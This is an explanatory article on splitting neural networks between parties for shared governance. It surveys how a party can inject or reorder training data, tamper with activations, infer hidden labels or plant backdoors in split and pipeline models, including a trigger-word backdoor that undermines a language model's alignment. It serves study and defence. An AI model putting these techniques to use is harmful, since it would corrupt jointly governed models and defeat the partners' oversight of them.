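# Training-data injection attacks on neural networks split between parties for shared governance

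## How a model is divided so that each party must consent to its use

Several organisations can share control of a neural network by each keeping a piece of it. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, so if one company holds the first half and another holds the second, neither can train the network further or get an answer from it unless the other does its share of the computing. *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (Martic, Leike and colleagues, 2018), from the AI company DeepMind, proposed this as a way to achieve "shared model governance" with little extra computation. Under shared model governance, two or more parties train a model together and each must consent to every use of it.

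Parties might divide a model this way for different reasons. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke et al., 2023) mentions partners who have pooled their datasets, computers or researchers and want to be sure of their share of the profits. It also mentions a firm that gives an outside body partial control to show that it complies with a law, since that body would then know how and when the firm uses the model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025), a survey of technical tools for AI policy, adds state-backed institutes from several countries that want to do research together.

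Dividing the network gives each party a say over whether a training step happens, but much less say over what the network learns from it. A party that supplies training examples can slip in some of its own choosing, and these will change the other parties' pieces as well as its own.

### What passes through a network

A neural network consists of layers, each of which holds parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model has billions of them. The first layer combines the numbers that represent an input, such as a photograph, with its own parameters and sends the results, called activations, to the second layer. Each later layer does the same with the activations it receives, and the last layer produces the prediction. This computation is called the forward pass, and running a trained model (inference) requires only this pass.

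Training adds a backward pass. Each training example comes with a label, the correct answer, such as the name of the animal in a photograph or, for a language model, the next word of the text. A formula turns the gap between prediction and label into a single number, the loss. The backward pass then runs from the last layer to the first, computing a gradient for every parameter, which measures how much the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Each parameter then moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Training a large model repeats this cycle a great many times, usually on small batches of examples.

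In the backward pass, a layer computes its gradients from the activations it received and the gradient of the loss with respect to its output activations, which the layer above sends back. It does not need the other layers' parameters or the label. The parties can therefore split the network between any two layers, and only activations and gradients have to cross the boundary, called the cut layer.

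### The protocol of Alice and Bob

In the example that Martic and colleagues use, Alice holds the first layer and Bob holds all the others. A training step goes as follows:

1. Alice runs the forward pass through her layer.
2. She passes her activations across the cut to Bob.
3. Bob runs them through his own layers to get a prediction, compares it with the label to find the loss, and works backward as far as the cut.
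4. He sends the gradients at the cut back to Alice.
5. Alice finishes the backward pass through her own layer.

Alice computes a = f_A(x; θ_A) from the example x and her parameters θ_A. Bob computes the prediction ŷ = f_B(a; θ_B) and the loss L, which compares ŷ with the label y. He sends Alice g = ∂L/∂a. She multiplies g by ∂a/∂θ_A, which she can compute alone, to get the gradient for her parameters.

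Suppose Alice and Bob each hold one parameter, 2 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob, and each layer multiplies its input by its parameter. Alice's example is the number 3, so she sends Bob 2 × 3 = 6, and Bob predicts 0.5 × 6 = 3. Bob holds the label, which is 5. The loss is half the squared error, so its gradient with respect to the prediction is 3 − 5 = −2. The gradient for Bob's parameter is −2 × 6 = −12, and he sends Alice −2 × 0.5 = −1. She multiplies that by her input to get her gradient, −3. If each subtracts a hundredth of their gradient from their parameter, Bob's rises to 0.62 and Alice's to 2.03, and the prediction for this example rises to about 3.78, closer to the label. They exchanged only the 6 and the −1, so Bob never received Alice's input and Alice never received the label.

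Each party consents by running its part of the model and refuses by not running it. If Bob switches off his machine, Alice has only one layer and can't run the full model. No cryptography protects Bob's part, but the compute needed to train a substitute stops Alice from building one. Martic and colleagues measured how much compute it takes to restore a network that lacks a single layer or block. In many of their settings, regaining full performance took about 40% of the original training compute. Alice is worse off because she has only one layer and would have to replace all the others.

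### Why not encrypt the model instead

Two older techniques offer firmer guarantees. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. A third party could train a model that it cannot read, while several governing parties each hold a share of the key and so keep control over how anyone uses the model. Secure multiparty computation uses no single key. It splits every number into random-looking shares, one for each party, which add up to the number but reveal nothing individually. The parties can add two secret numbers by each adding their own shares. But a neural network's computation consists largely of multiplications, which are harder and require the parties to exchange messages.

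Martic and colleagues turned to splitting the model because the overheads of homomorphic encryption and multiparty computation ruled out training a large network. Their figures describe the state of the art in 2018. Homomorphic encryption increased computing by a factor of more than 1,000, and storage by a similar factor. Multiparty computation required more than 24 times the computing, plus more than 16 bytes of traffic for every multiplication of 16-bit numbers. Researchers had used both methods on small datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Splitting adds very little computing and an amount of traffic that Martic and colleagues considered manageable.

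Both techniques have improved considerably since then, but the gains are hard to compare because most recent measurements are of inference, which is far easier than training. Reuel and colleagues put the slowdown of the best encrypted deep learning at about 100 times. *Federated Inference* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 times for multiparty inference on fairly simple networks, not counting network delay between the parties. In *Beyond Latency*, Huang, Maeng and Suh (2026) estimated how long BERT-Base, a language model with 110 million parameters, would take to process one input of 128 tokens (roughly, word fragments). Including preparation, the faster of two multiparty methods took 9.1 seconds when a local network joined the two parties and 55 seconds over a long-distance link of the same bandwidth. Homomorphic encryption took about 149 seconds in either case. The long-distance figure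 is the relevant one for governance, since parties that need protection from each other will seldom keep their machines in the same room.

Encrypted inference has become feasible for larger models. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran an 8-billion-parameter model on an encrypted 128-token input in 366 seconds on a single high-end graphics processor. But the server in their system holds the model's weights unencrypted, so the encryption hides the user's text from the model's owner without giving anyone else control over the model.

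Encrypted training remains much further behind. Mihara (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing*, trained a network with 196 inputs and 32 hidden units on 4,800 shrunken MNIST images. Ten passes over the images took 49 minutes on a graphics processor and reached 90.35% accuracy, almost the same as without encryption. One person holds the key, and Mihara states that the design does not provide for shared custody of it, which shared governance would need. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *VeilTune*, describe what they believe is the first system to fine-tune a pretrained language model with the whole backward pass inside multiparty computation. It trains only a small add-on to RoBERTa-large, a public model from 2019, and comes within 1.7 percentage points of ordinary training on four tasks. On the one task where they report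 the comparison, it is 26 times faster than fine-tuning the full model under multiparty computation. The protocol gives the finished add-on to a single party, which ends any joint control once training is complete.

These systems are designed to keep data or models private, and none of them trains a large model from scratch. The argument about computational overhead that Martic and colleagues made in 2018 therefore still holds for large-scale training, even if their figures are out of date. Reuel and colleagues mention a third option, secure hardware, in which the parties load a program into a protected area of a chip and the chip certifies which program is running. They describe its use for shared governance as hypothetical.

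### The main ways to divide a network

Most of what researchers know about divided networks comes from split learning, a technique for protecting privacy. A client, such as a hospital, runs the first layers on its own premises so that raw records never leave, and a server with more computing power runs the rest. *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) describes several layouts, and work on decentralised training adds another. For governance, the layouts differ most in who sees the examples and labels and who can halt training by refusing to take part.

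| Layout | Who holds the examples | Who holds the labels | Whose refusal halts training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input part against output part: one party has the first layers and the other has the rest | The party with the input part | Usually the party with the output part, which needs them to compute the loss | Either party's |
| Vertical: each party has an input part for its own features, and one party joins the results | Every party holds some of the facts about each case | One party, the label holder, which commonly has the output part too | The label holder's; the others can continue without a feature party only by changing the model |
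| U-shaped: one party has the first and last layers and the other has the middle | The party with both ends | The same party | Either party's |
| Pipeline: many parties each have a block of consecutive layers, with several copies of each block | Whoever feeds the first block; the data may be public | Whoever feeds the last block; for a language model, the labels are the next words of the same text | Only that of all the holders of one block together |

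Alice and Bob's protocol belongs to the first row. OpenMined's *Split Neural Networks on PySyft and PyTorch*, a tutorial from an open-source community that builds privacy software, uses the same two characters and gives Alice unlabelled data and Bob the labels. It also covers the case of several Alices, such as hospitals with the same kind of records on different patients. The first Alice trains with Bob and then sends a copy of her part to the next, who does the same. This works well for privacy but rather badly for joint control, because afterwards Bob needs only one willing Alice to run the model.

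The vertical layout, also called vertical federated learning, suits parties that hold different data about the same people. Shabbir and colleagues give the example of a bank and an online shop that build a credit-scoring model together. The bank's part of the network processes financial records, the shop's part processes purchases, and a third part combines their activations into a score. Neither company holds a complete training example. Many published experiments on poisoning divided networks use this layout.

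In the U-shaped layout, the data owner sends activations to the server, receives further activations back, and finishes the prediction itself. This lets the data owner keep the labels private as well as the inputs. The server, which computes the middle of every training step, sees neither and so has less information than in any other two-party layout.

Developers of very large models already split the layers across many machines because one machine cannot hold them all. Each machine's block of layers is called a pipeline stage. Decentralised projects do the same with volunteers or paying members across the internet, and keep several replicas of each stage so that training continues when a participant drops out. These replicas are a drawback for shared governance because they also let the system keep running when a member objects. A consortium that wanted each member to have a veto would have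 to give each one a stage that nobody else holds, and accept that a power cut at one member would stop the whole system.

### How far the idea has travelled

Reuel and colleagues found relatively little prior work on splitting models for shared governance. They cite the experiments of Martic and colleagues and research on split networks for data privacy, and they call for further proofs of concept and for tests of how well the method works. It is unclear whether any organisation has since divided a model for joint control, and the closest documented systems have other purposes.

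*Beyond Training* (2026) describes how networks such as Petals spread a single request over many machines whose owners have no particular reason to trust one another, but these networks do so to pool computing power rather than to require consent. *Training AI to be Loyal* (2025) has a closer aim, defining a community-owned model as one that a user can access only with the community's approval. It uses fingerprinting, which plants tens of thousands of hidden marks in a model so that the community can later prove that a copy is its own. Everyone involved can still hold the complete weights, so fingerprinting helps detect unapproved use but cannot block it as a missing layer does.

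The most similar design is from the company Pluralis Research. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline in which no participant ever holds the full set of weights. A participant could still try to copy every stage by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. To prevent old copies from fitting together, two neighbouring stages share a new random invertible matrix T at regular intervals. One multiplies its last weight matrix V by T, and the other multiplies its first weight matrix U by the inverse, T⁻¹. Since V T T⁻¹ U = V U, the network computes the same function, but a stage copied before the change no longer matches a neighbour copied after it. On two language models of about half a billion and one billion parameters, 10,000 such changes left performance essentially unaffected, and the procedure added 1.6% to training time.

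This design controls who can possess the model, with far less overhead than encryption, but its purpose is commercial. If nobody can take the model, the members can charge for access and divide the revenue among those who trained it. The design uses replicas and assigns participants to stages at random, so no single member can approve or block a given step.

### Consent to a step without knowledge of its content

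In the toy case above, Alice and Bob each consented to a training step without knowing what its example would teach the model. Bob could take part or refuse, and he could record that the step took place, but he could not tell from the 6 he received that Alice had started from a 3, let alone whether the 3 was an honest measurement or made up. Alice could not tell the label from the −1 that came back to her, and if Bob had swapped the correct label for a false one, she would still have adjusted her parameter.

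An injected example is a training example that one party adds for its own ends without the other parties' informed consent. Data poisoning is the broader term for any attempt to change a model's behaviour by adding or altering training examples. The aim is often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model learns in training and that stays inactive until an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. For example, a small yellow square in the corner of a photograph might make an image classifier answer "cat" whatever the photograph shows. Researchers measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model does what the attacker wants.

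Encryption would not solve this problem. Xie and colleagues point out that a party can follow their multiparty protocol exactly and still choose its own inputs. Encryption would also hide the activations, so the other parties would see even less of the examples than Bob does.

The experiments of Martic and colleagues did not test training-data injection. They trained image classifiers and game-playing agents in the normal way, reset one part of the finished network, and measured how much retraining it took to restore performance. They assumed that the attacker had the entire training dataset and every parameter except the missing ones, but that the parties had trained the model honestly. They say only in the closing discussion that the security of splitting needs further study, partly because an attacker might also "be able to inject their own training data".

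The remark deserves to be taken seriously, because Shabbir and colleagues conclude that split learning lacks robust ways to verify the integrity of training, which leaves it open to poisoning and backdoors, especially when many clients take part. Unlike a hospital and its server, governance partners don't need to keep the data secret from each other, so they could agree on a list of training examples before they begin. Even then, Bob would have to trust that the activations he receives come from examples on the list. To check, he would have to run those examples through Alice's layer himself, but the arrangement is designed to keep that layer from him.

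## How one injected example changes every part of the model

A training step adjusts every layer of a network, no matter which party's machine holds that layer. An attacker who controls only one training example can therefore change parameters that another party keeps secret.

### One example and two sets of parameters

The chain rule of calculus explains how this happens. It gives the gradient for any parameter as a product of terms, one for each step of arithmetic between that parameter and the loss. In the smallest possible split model, Alice holds one parameter, a, and computes h = a·x from the input x. Bob holds one parameter, b, and computes the prediction b·h. The loss is L = ½(b·h − y)², where y is the label. If e stands for the error, b·h − y, the gradients are:

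- for Bob's parameter, ∂L/∂b = e·h = e·a·x
- at the cut, ∂L/∂h = e·b, which Bob sends to Alice
- for Alice's parameter, ∂L/∂a = e·b·x

Bob's gradient depends on the input x, and Alice's depends on the label y, which is part of e, even though neither x nor y crosses the cut.

Suppose a and b both equal 1, and each party subtracts its gradient times a learning rate of 0.01 at every step. The correct answer always equals the input, and the model has already learned this. For the clean example x = 1, y = 1, the model predicts 1, so the error is 0 and neither parameter changes.

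Now someone injects the example x = 2, y = −2. Alice sends Bob 2, and he predicts 2. The error is 2 − (−2) = 4, so the gradient for Bob's parameter is 4 × 2 = 8. He sends Alice 4 × 1 = 4, and she multiplies it by her input, 2, to get a gradient of 8 as well. Each party subtracts 0.08, which leaves a and b at 0.92. The prediction for the clean example falls from 1 to 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464.

Reversing the injected example's effect takes many more steps than causing it. One further step on the clean example raises the prediction only to 0.849, and it takes about 140 such steps to bring it back above 0.99. The injected example caused a large change because the gradient is proportional to both the error and the input, and both were large. Training in batches reduces this effect. If the injected example shared a batch with 99 clean ones that the model already fitted, the average gradient would be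 0.08 and the clean prediction would fall only to 0.9984. An attacker must therefore repeat the injected examples or design them carefully.

Either party could have created this example. Alice could have taken an honest record with input −2 and label −2 and reversed the sign of the input. Bob could have taken an honest record with input 2 and label 2 and reversed the sign of the label. In both cases, 2 crosses the cut in one direction and 4 crosses in the other.

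If Alice were the attacker, Bob could observe the activation 2, his own label of −2, a loss of 8 where the clean example gave 0, and the fall in his parameter. He could not infer x from the activation, since a = 0.5 and x = 4 would also produce 2. The high loss might make him suspicious, but a clerical error would produce the same loss. He would not see Alice's parameter change. The next time she processed the clean example, he would receive 0.92 instead of 1, but he would notice the difference only if he knew it was the same example.

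Splitting a network between parties does not itself stop an example from influencing every part. In a real network, however, some parameters receive a gradient of zero from a given example, and the parties may agree to freeze certain layers, leaving them unchanged during training.

### What each party can see and alter

An attacker's options depend on its position in the model. One organisation may occupy several of the positions below. For example, Bob holds both the labels and the output part.

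| Position | What the party sees | What the party can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier with no part of the model | Its own examples, and perhaps the finished model's answers | Its inputs, and its labels unless someone else does the labelling |
| Holder of the input part | Raw inputs, its own parameters, the activations it sends and the gradients that come back | Inputs, activations and its own parameters |
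| Label holder | Labels, predictions and the loss | Labels, and through them the gradients for every layer |
| Holder of a middle stage | Activations from the stage before, gradients from the stage after, and its own parameters | The activations it passes forward, the gradients it passes back and its own parameters |
| Holder of the output part | Activations at the cut, its own parameters and the predictions | The gradients it sends back, its own parameters and the predictions it releases |

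The holder of the input part can attack without a false example by sending activations that no real input would produce, which Shabbir and colleagues call embedding poisoning. The holder's main limitation is that it lacks the labels. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025), a review of attacks on split learning, points out that a client in Alice's position must infer the labels before it can plant a backdoor. In the U-shaped layout, the client holds both inputs and labels and can change them together. Keeping the labels away from the server protects privacy but also removes a check on the client.

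A party with a middle stage handles neither inputs nor labels, so it cannot inject an example in the ordinary sense, but it can still corrupt the model. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker control of one intermediate stage of a language model but not of the dataset. The attacker planted a backdoor during post-training, the further training that shapes how a language model behaves. Including the trigger word in a prompt then cut the model's measured rate of aligned behaviour from 80% to 6%. Even after additional safety training, the attack succeeded in 60% of cases. Tests in *SENTINEL* (2026), which proposes a way to verify pipeline training, found that tampering with activations is as serious a threat as tampering with gradients. A consortium that vetted every training example would still be exposed to attacks by the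 members holding its middle stages.

### What the attacker is trying to achieve

The simplest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy. In the extreme case the attacker stops the model from learning at all, which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) classes as denial of service. False labels are enough to cause harm. Shabbir and colleagues cite an experiment in which some clients in a split-learning system mislabelled their data from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Recall, the share of a class's images that the model recognises, fell by 12.58% when a tenth of the clients were malicious and by up to 47.31% when half were. This attack is rather crude for a governance partner, because the attacker also loses the use of a good model and the other partners can see the drop in accuracy.

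A backdoor avoids both problems because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. The VILLAIN attack lets a party in Alice's position plant a backdoor without knowing the labels. Some attackers need no trigger and instead choose one specific input in advance. They might want an airport scanner to pass a particular piece of luggage, and testing the scanner on other bags would not reveal the attack.

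Extraction aims instead to learn what the other parties hold. The attacker might submit chosen examples and use the returned gradients to work out the layers it doesn't have, and any change to the model is a side effect.

The attacker may also seek to dominate joint decisions, so that the other parties take part in every prediction but have no influence on the answer. *ADI* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) studied this in vertical federated learning, using the case of a financial technology firm and a bank that score borrowers together. It looked for inputs from the firm that would fix the score whatever the bank supplied. Formally, an attacker's input x* is dominating if the variance of the output f(x*, z), over the values z that the other party normally supplies, is at most a small number ε.

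Such inputs were common. In a test on handwritten digits, over 33.9% of the crafted inputs passed a strict dominance threshold of 95%. When Pang and colleagues applied an older technique, which finds a single disturbance that fools a classifier on many images, none of the inputs passed. Some joint systems pay each participant according to how much its data contributed to a prediction, so a dominating party would also receive most of the money.

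Pang and colleagues attacked honestly trained models at inference, so their attack needs no injected training examples. It matters for shared governance because a party can keep its veto over whether the model runs but have no influence on the result. Injected examples might make it easier for an attacker to dominate the result by teaching the model to rely on the attacker's features, but Pang and colleagues did not test this.

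### How much of the model the attacker needs to know

How much a split hinders an attacker depends on which parameters the attack requires.

The *feature-collision* attack requires only the layers that turn an input into features, the activations from which the last layer makes its decision. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, developed it for image classifiers. Suppose the attacker wants the model to call a certain photograph of a fish a dog. She takes a photograph of a dog and makes small changes to its pixels until its features nearly match those of the fish. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, t for the fish and s for the original dog, she looks for the image p that minimises

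‖f(p) − f(t)‖² + β‖p − s‖²

The first term pulls the image's features towards those of the fish. The second keeps the image looking like the original dog, and β sets the balance between the two. Anyone checking the image sees a dog and labels it correctly. Training then shifts the class boundary to put this image on the dog side, and the fish ends up there too because its features are almost identical.

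Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a ready-made image network, with all layers frozen except the last. They trained that layer on 900 dogs, 900 fish and a single poisoned image. They ran the experiment 1,099 times, each with a different target, and the attack always worked. Overall accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. They acknowledge that the set-up partly explains the perfect success rate. The last layer had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poisoned one.

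The experiment closely matches a split in which Alice holds frozen feature layers and Bob trains a final layer on top of them. Alice needs only her own layers to design the poisoned image, and the attack works even if Bob labels every image honestly. An outside data supplier could do the same if the feature layers came from a public model.

If the feature layers are secret, the attacker has to guess at them, and two networks may represent the same image quite differently. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) partly addresses this by designing the poisoned images against several substitute networks at once. Because the networks produce features of different sizes, the method rescales the distances so that no single network dominates the search.

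### What happens when every layer is still learning

The simple version of the attack assumes frozen layers, so it fails when the parties train a model together from the beginning and every layer changes.

Shafahi and colleagues showed the problem on a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, starting from pretrained weights and allowing every layer to change. A single poisoned image failed because it relied on flaws in the early layers that gave a picture of one class the features of another. Training on the correctly labelled picture corrected those flaws, so the poisoned image's features again resembled those of its own class, while the target's features stayed the same.

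Much of the effect returned when the attack used about 50 poisoned images, made from different originals, with a copy of the target blended into each at 30% opacity. The network could no longer easily separate the target from all of these images, so training moved the target into the wrong class along with them. The attack then succeeded about 60% of the time when the target was a bird and the wrong class was dog.

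A split model may give the attacker a way around this. Alice holds the early layers, which made the correction. She could compute her gradients but not apply them, keeping her layers frozen while appearing to cooperate. Bob's layers would keep learning and might still separate the target from the poisoned images, so she would not fully recover the conditions of the one-image attack. The experiments did not involve split models, so they did not test this.

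*Gradient matching* deals with changing layers more directly. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, began from the training step itself. The attacker would like to insert the target image with a false label, but a human checker would notice. She therefore alters correctly labelled images until their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of that forbidden example. Ordinary training on the altered images then pushes the model towards the false answer. The attacker minimises

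1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient from the target with its false label, g_poison is the summed gradient from the altered images, and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The toy model offers a simple illustration. An attacker who wants the answer 0 for the input 1 would need a gradient of 1 for each parameter. The injected example gave 8 for each, which is the same direction with a larger step.

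These gradients cover the parameters of every layer, so in principle the attacker needs the whole model, but in practice a substitute works. Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its layers, but not its starting weights or the random order of its batches. They designed the poisoned images on one trained model, then tested them on new models trained from scratch. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images altered, the attack succeeded 90% of the time on ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective in the same set-up. On a six-layer network the rates were much closer, at 86.25% and 52.5% respectively.

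The attacker calculates the poisoned images on one fixed set of weights, so they could stop working as the weights change during training. A standard result in optimisation is that each training step also advances the attacker's goal if the two gradients stay aligned and the learning rate is small enough. The alignment isn't guaranteed to last, but in the experiments the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on the poisoned data, whereas it turned negative on clean data.

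The substitute has to resemble the real model. On a separate benchmark with smaller pixel changes, images designed on ResNet-18 succeeded 45% of the time against that architecture, 36% against the fairly similar MobileNet-V2 and only 8% against VGG11. Designing them on two networks of each type raised the success rate against VGG11 to 35%. Keeping the architecture secret therefore helps the defender somewhat, but governance partners may find this hard because they have to agree on the architecture before they can divide the model. Data for training a substitute is also easy to find. Shabbir and colleagues note that an attacker on split learning can mount an effective attack using a dataset with a similar distribution to the original.

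The attack also worked on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. Changing 0.05% of the training images succeeded 80% of the time against ResNet-18, and preparing those images took less than four hours on a graphics processor. These results all come from image classifiers that one party trained in one place, so they do not establish how well a substitute would replace Bob's half of a large language model. They do suggest that hiding half the weights is a weak defence if the attacker can build something similar to the hidden half.

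### Harm from genuine examples in a chosen order

An attacker who controls the batch schedule may be able to damage the model without altering any example. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, processes examples in random batches on the assumption that each batch roughly represents the whole dataset, and the attacker can schedule batches that break this assumption.

The timing of false examples also affects how well an attack works. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), backdoors were most successful when the poisoned examples were spread evenly through training. When they all came at the start, continued training on clean data could reduce the attack success rate almost to zero.

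Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, showed that order alone can do harm. Let θ₁ be the parameters before a pass through N batches, η the learning rate and L_j the loss on batch j. The parameters after the pass are approximately

θ₁ − η Σ_j ∇L_j(θ₁) + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} ∇∇L_j(θ₁) ∇L_k(θ₁)

The first sum is the same in any order, but the second depends on which batches k came before batch j, because each batch changes the parameters used to compute the next gradient. The effect is small in the toy model, where the clean prediction ends at 0.8464 if the clean example comes before the injected one and at 0.849 if it comes after.

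The attacker had no access to the model. During the first epoch (one pass through the data), it observed the examples and trained a small substitute model on them. After that, it ranked the examples by the substitute's loss and fed them to the real model in an unhelpful order, such as easiest to hardest. On CIFAR-10, reordering whole batches reduced a ResNet-18's test accuracy from 90.5% to between 78% and 80%. When the attacker instead regrouped individual images into new batches, the model's best accuracy was between 26% and 31%, which it reached in the first epoch, before the attack began. In later epochs, its accuracy was little better than chance.

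Reordering whole batches barely affected a news-article classifier, and it lowered the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by less than two percentage points when the experimenters resampled the data every epoch. Regrouping still did severe damage on CIFAR-10 under the same resampling. In *Let the Neurons Die* (2026), the attacker chose only a short opening sequence of examples. Accuracy over five epochs fell below that of normal training, but the model kept learning, and the paper calls the effect modest.

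An attacker can also plant a backdoor by choosing which training examples the model sees and in what order. Shumailov and colleagues used a form of gradient matching in which they sampled sets of genuine, correctly labelled images and picked the set whose gradient was closest to that of images carrying the trigger. With a trigger pattern spread across the whole picture, the model gave the attacker's answer on 91% of test images, compared with over 99% when the training data contained the trigger itself. That attacker could compute the real model's losses. When the attacker had only a substitute model, which is closer to Alice's situation, the rate was between 49% and 68% depending on batch size, and it varied widely between target classes. A second trigger, made of nine white lines, was much less effective, with a rate of 16% to 18% using a substitute, where chance would give about 10%.

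In the two-party protocol, Alice feeds in the examples, so she normally controls the schedule. An agreed list of training data would not limit her choice of order, since every example she used would be on it. Mathematical guarantees against poisoning may not cover reordering either. For example, the certification method in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* assumes that the order of examples is the same before and after poisoning. Shumailov and colleagues recommend that developers be able to show where the randomness behind their batches came from. Governance partners could derive the order from a random number that they all contribute to. If Alice chose the number alone, she could try thousands in private and keep the one whose order suited her best.

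## Backdoors planted by a party that supplies inputs

A party that supplies both inputs and labels can plant a backdoor in a split network almost as easily as in an ordinary one. It adds a trigger to some of its examples, labels them with the answer it wants, and follows the training protocol. The attack is harder when someone else holds the labels, because the attacker can't change them and usually can't see them.

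### When the attacker also supplies the labels

*How to backdoor split learning* (2023) tested the easy case for an attacker, in which a client runs the input part of the network on its own data and inserts examples that contain a trigger. The paper gives two ways of labelling these examples, for different applications, and reports high attack accuracy with no loss of performance on the model's ordinary task. The server in such a system receives only activations and labels, so it cannot easily notice that a picture labelled "cat" shows a dog.

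A malicious client can also affect the other clients directly. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence against this for U-shaped systems in which clients take turns. Shabbir and colleagues describe how the malicious client trains on data containing the trigger and sends its updated layers to the server, which forwards them to the next client as its starting point.

This is the relevant case for language models, because whoever supplies the text also supplies the labels. Partners who share an image classifier could give the labels to a separate party, and most research on split networks assumes this arrangement.

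### Why missing labels make the attack harder

Suppose Alice wants the model to classify any photograph with her trigger as "cat", but Bob holds the labels. If she adds the trigger to a picture of a truck, Bob still labels it "truck", and the model learns to ignore the trigger. She has to add it to pictures that Bob will label "cat" anyway. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. *VFLIP* (2024), a paper on defences, treats it as the only kind of backdoor open to a party without the labels in vertical federated learning.

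Alice therefore has to find out which of her examples are cats. She also needs a trigger strong enough for Bob's layers to learn, because the pictures already look like cats and training does little to make the model rely on anything else.

### How VILLAIN finds the target class

*VILLAIN* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) addressed both problems for the vertical layout. In its standard set-up, two parties each held half of the features and ran their own input part of the network, while a server held the labels and the output part. The attacker was one of these two parties and knew the label of a single example from the target class.

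The attacker learns other labels by swapping activations (which papers on vertical federated learning call embeddings). Suppose its one known example is a cat. When an unknown image comes up in training, the attacker sends the correct activations and records the gradient, g. The next time the same image comes up, it sends the known cat's activations instead and records the new gradient, ĝ. If the unknown image is also a cat, the output part receives cat-like activations with the label "cat", so the loss and the gradient stay small. If the image is a truck, the activations and the label conflict and the gradient grows. The attacker concludes that the image belongs to the target class if

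‖ĝ‖ / ‖g‖ ≤ θ and ‖g‖ ≤ μ

where ‖·‖ is the length of a gradient and θ and μ are thresholds. The second condition requires that the model was already fairly confident about the image before the swap. Sending a chosen input or chosen activations during training in order to read the gradient that comes back is known as a gradient query.

Swapping the activations of every image would disturb training, so the attacker trains a small classifier to pick the images most likely to belong to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attacker tested 14 of the 128 images in each batch. The attacker also varies the activations it swaps in, because a server might notice the same numbers arriving for different images. Across six datasets, between 90% and 96% of the examples the attacker assigned to the target class belonged to it.

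The attacker then adds a fixed pattern of small increases and decreases to its activations for those examples. It places the pattern where its activations vary most across examples, which makes the change harder to spot and gives the output part a signal to learn. Slight random changes to the pattern during training make the backdoor more robust. Before the attack, the attacker trains its part at a higher learning rate so that the output part depends on it more. The server may specify a learning rate, but it cannot easily check that a participant is using it.

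Once the model is in use, the attacker adds the pattern to its activations whenever it wants the target answer. It never needs to alter a raw example.

### How BadVFL differs

In *BadVFL*, Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro (2023) studied the same layout but had the attacker alter its raw data. The attacker uses a small labelled set, such as 40 images for CIFAR-10, to train a classifier on its own activations. This classifier estimates the labels of the real training examples.

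The attacker next picks a source class and a target class. If these are dogs and cats, the attacker wants the network to classify a dog with the trigger as a cat. The attacker takes some records that it believes the server has labelled "cat" and replaces its half of each image with a poisoned version whose activations resemble those of a dog with the trigger. The server still labels these records "cat", so the output part of the network learns to output "cat" for those activations. This resembles the feature-collision attack on undivided networks, except that the attacker controls only half of each image.

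The trigger was a patch of up to 5 × 5 pixels in a 32 × 32 image. Placing it where the attacker's own classifier was most sensitive raised the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 85%. Training lasted 100 rounds, and the attacker did best when it spent about the first 60 inferring labels and the rest poisoning. The success rate was 35% when it switched after 10 rounds, because its label estimates were poor, and 37% when it waited until round 90, because the output part had too little time to learn the backdoor.

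*VFLIP* describes a separate attack, also called BadVFL, by Xuan and colleagues. The attacker replaces its data for target-class records with data from other classes, then adds the trigger, so that the trigger is the only part of its data that predicts the target label.

In the main two-party results, Bai and colleagues measured the poisoned share as a fraction of all the activations the attacker sent, while Naseri and colleagues measured it as a fraction of the target class alone. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equal classes, 10% of one class is 1% of the whole dataset.

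| Attack | Dataset | Share poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy with the attack | Clean accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | MNIST (digits) | 1% of all examples | 100% | 96.1% | 95.8% |
| VILLAIN | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1% | 98.7% | 76.9% | 78.3% |
| VILLAIN | ImageNette (photographs) | 1% | 92.8% | 71.5% | 71.6% |
| VILLAIN | CINIC-10 (photographs) | 1% | 99.6% | 62.8% | 62.1% |
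| VILLAIN | Bank Marketing (table) | 1% | 97.8% | 90.6% | 91.0% |
| VILLAIN | Give-Me-Some-Credit (table) | 1% | 100% | 78.4% | 78.9% |
| BadVFL | CIFAR-10 | 10% of the target class | 85% | 77% | 81% |
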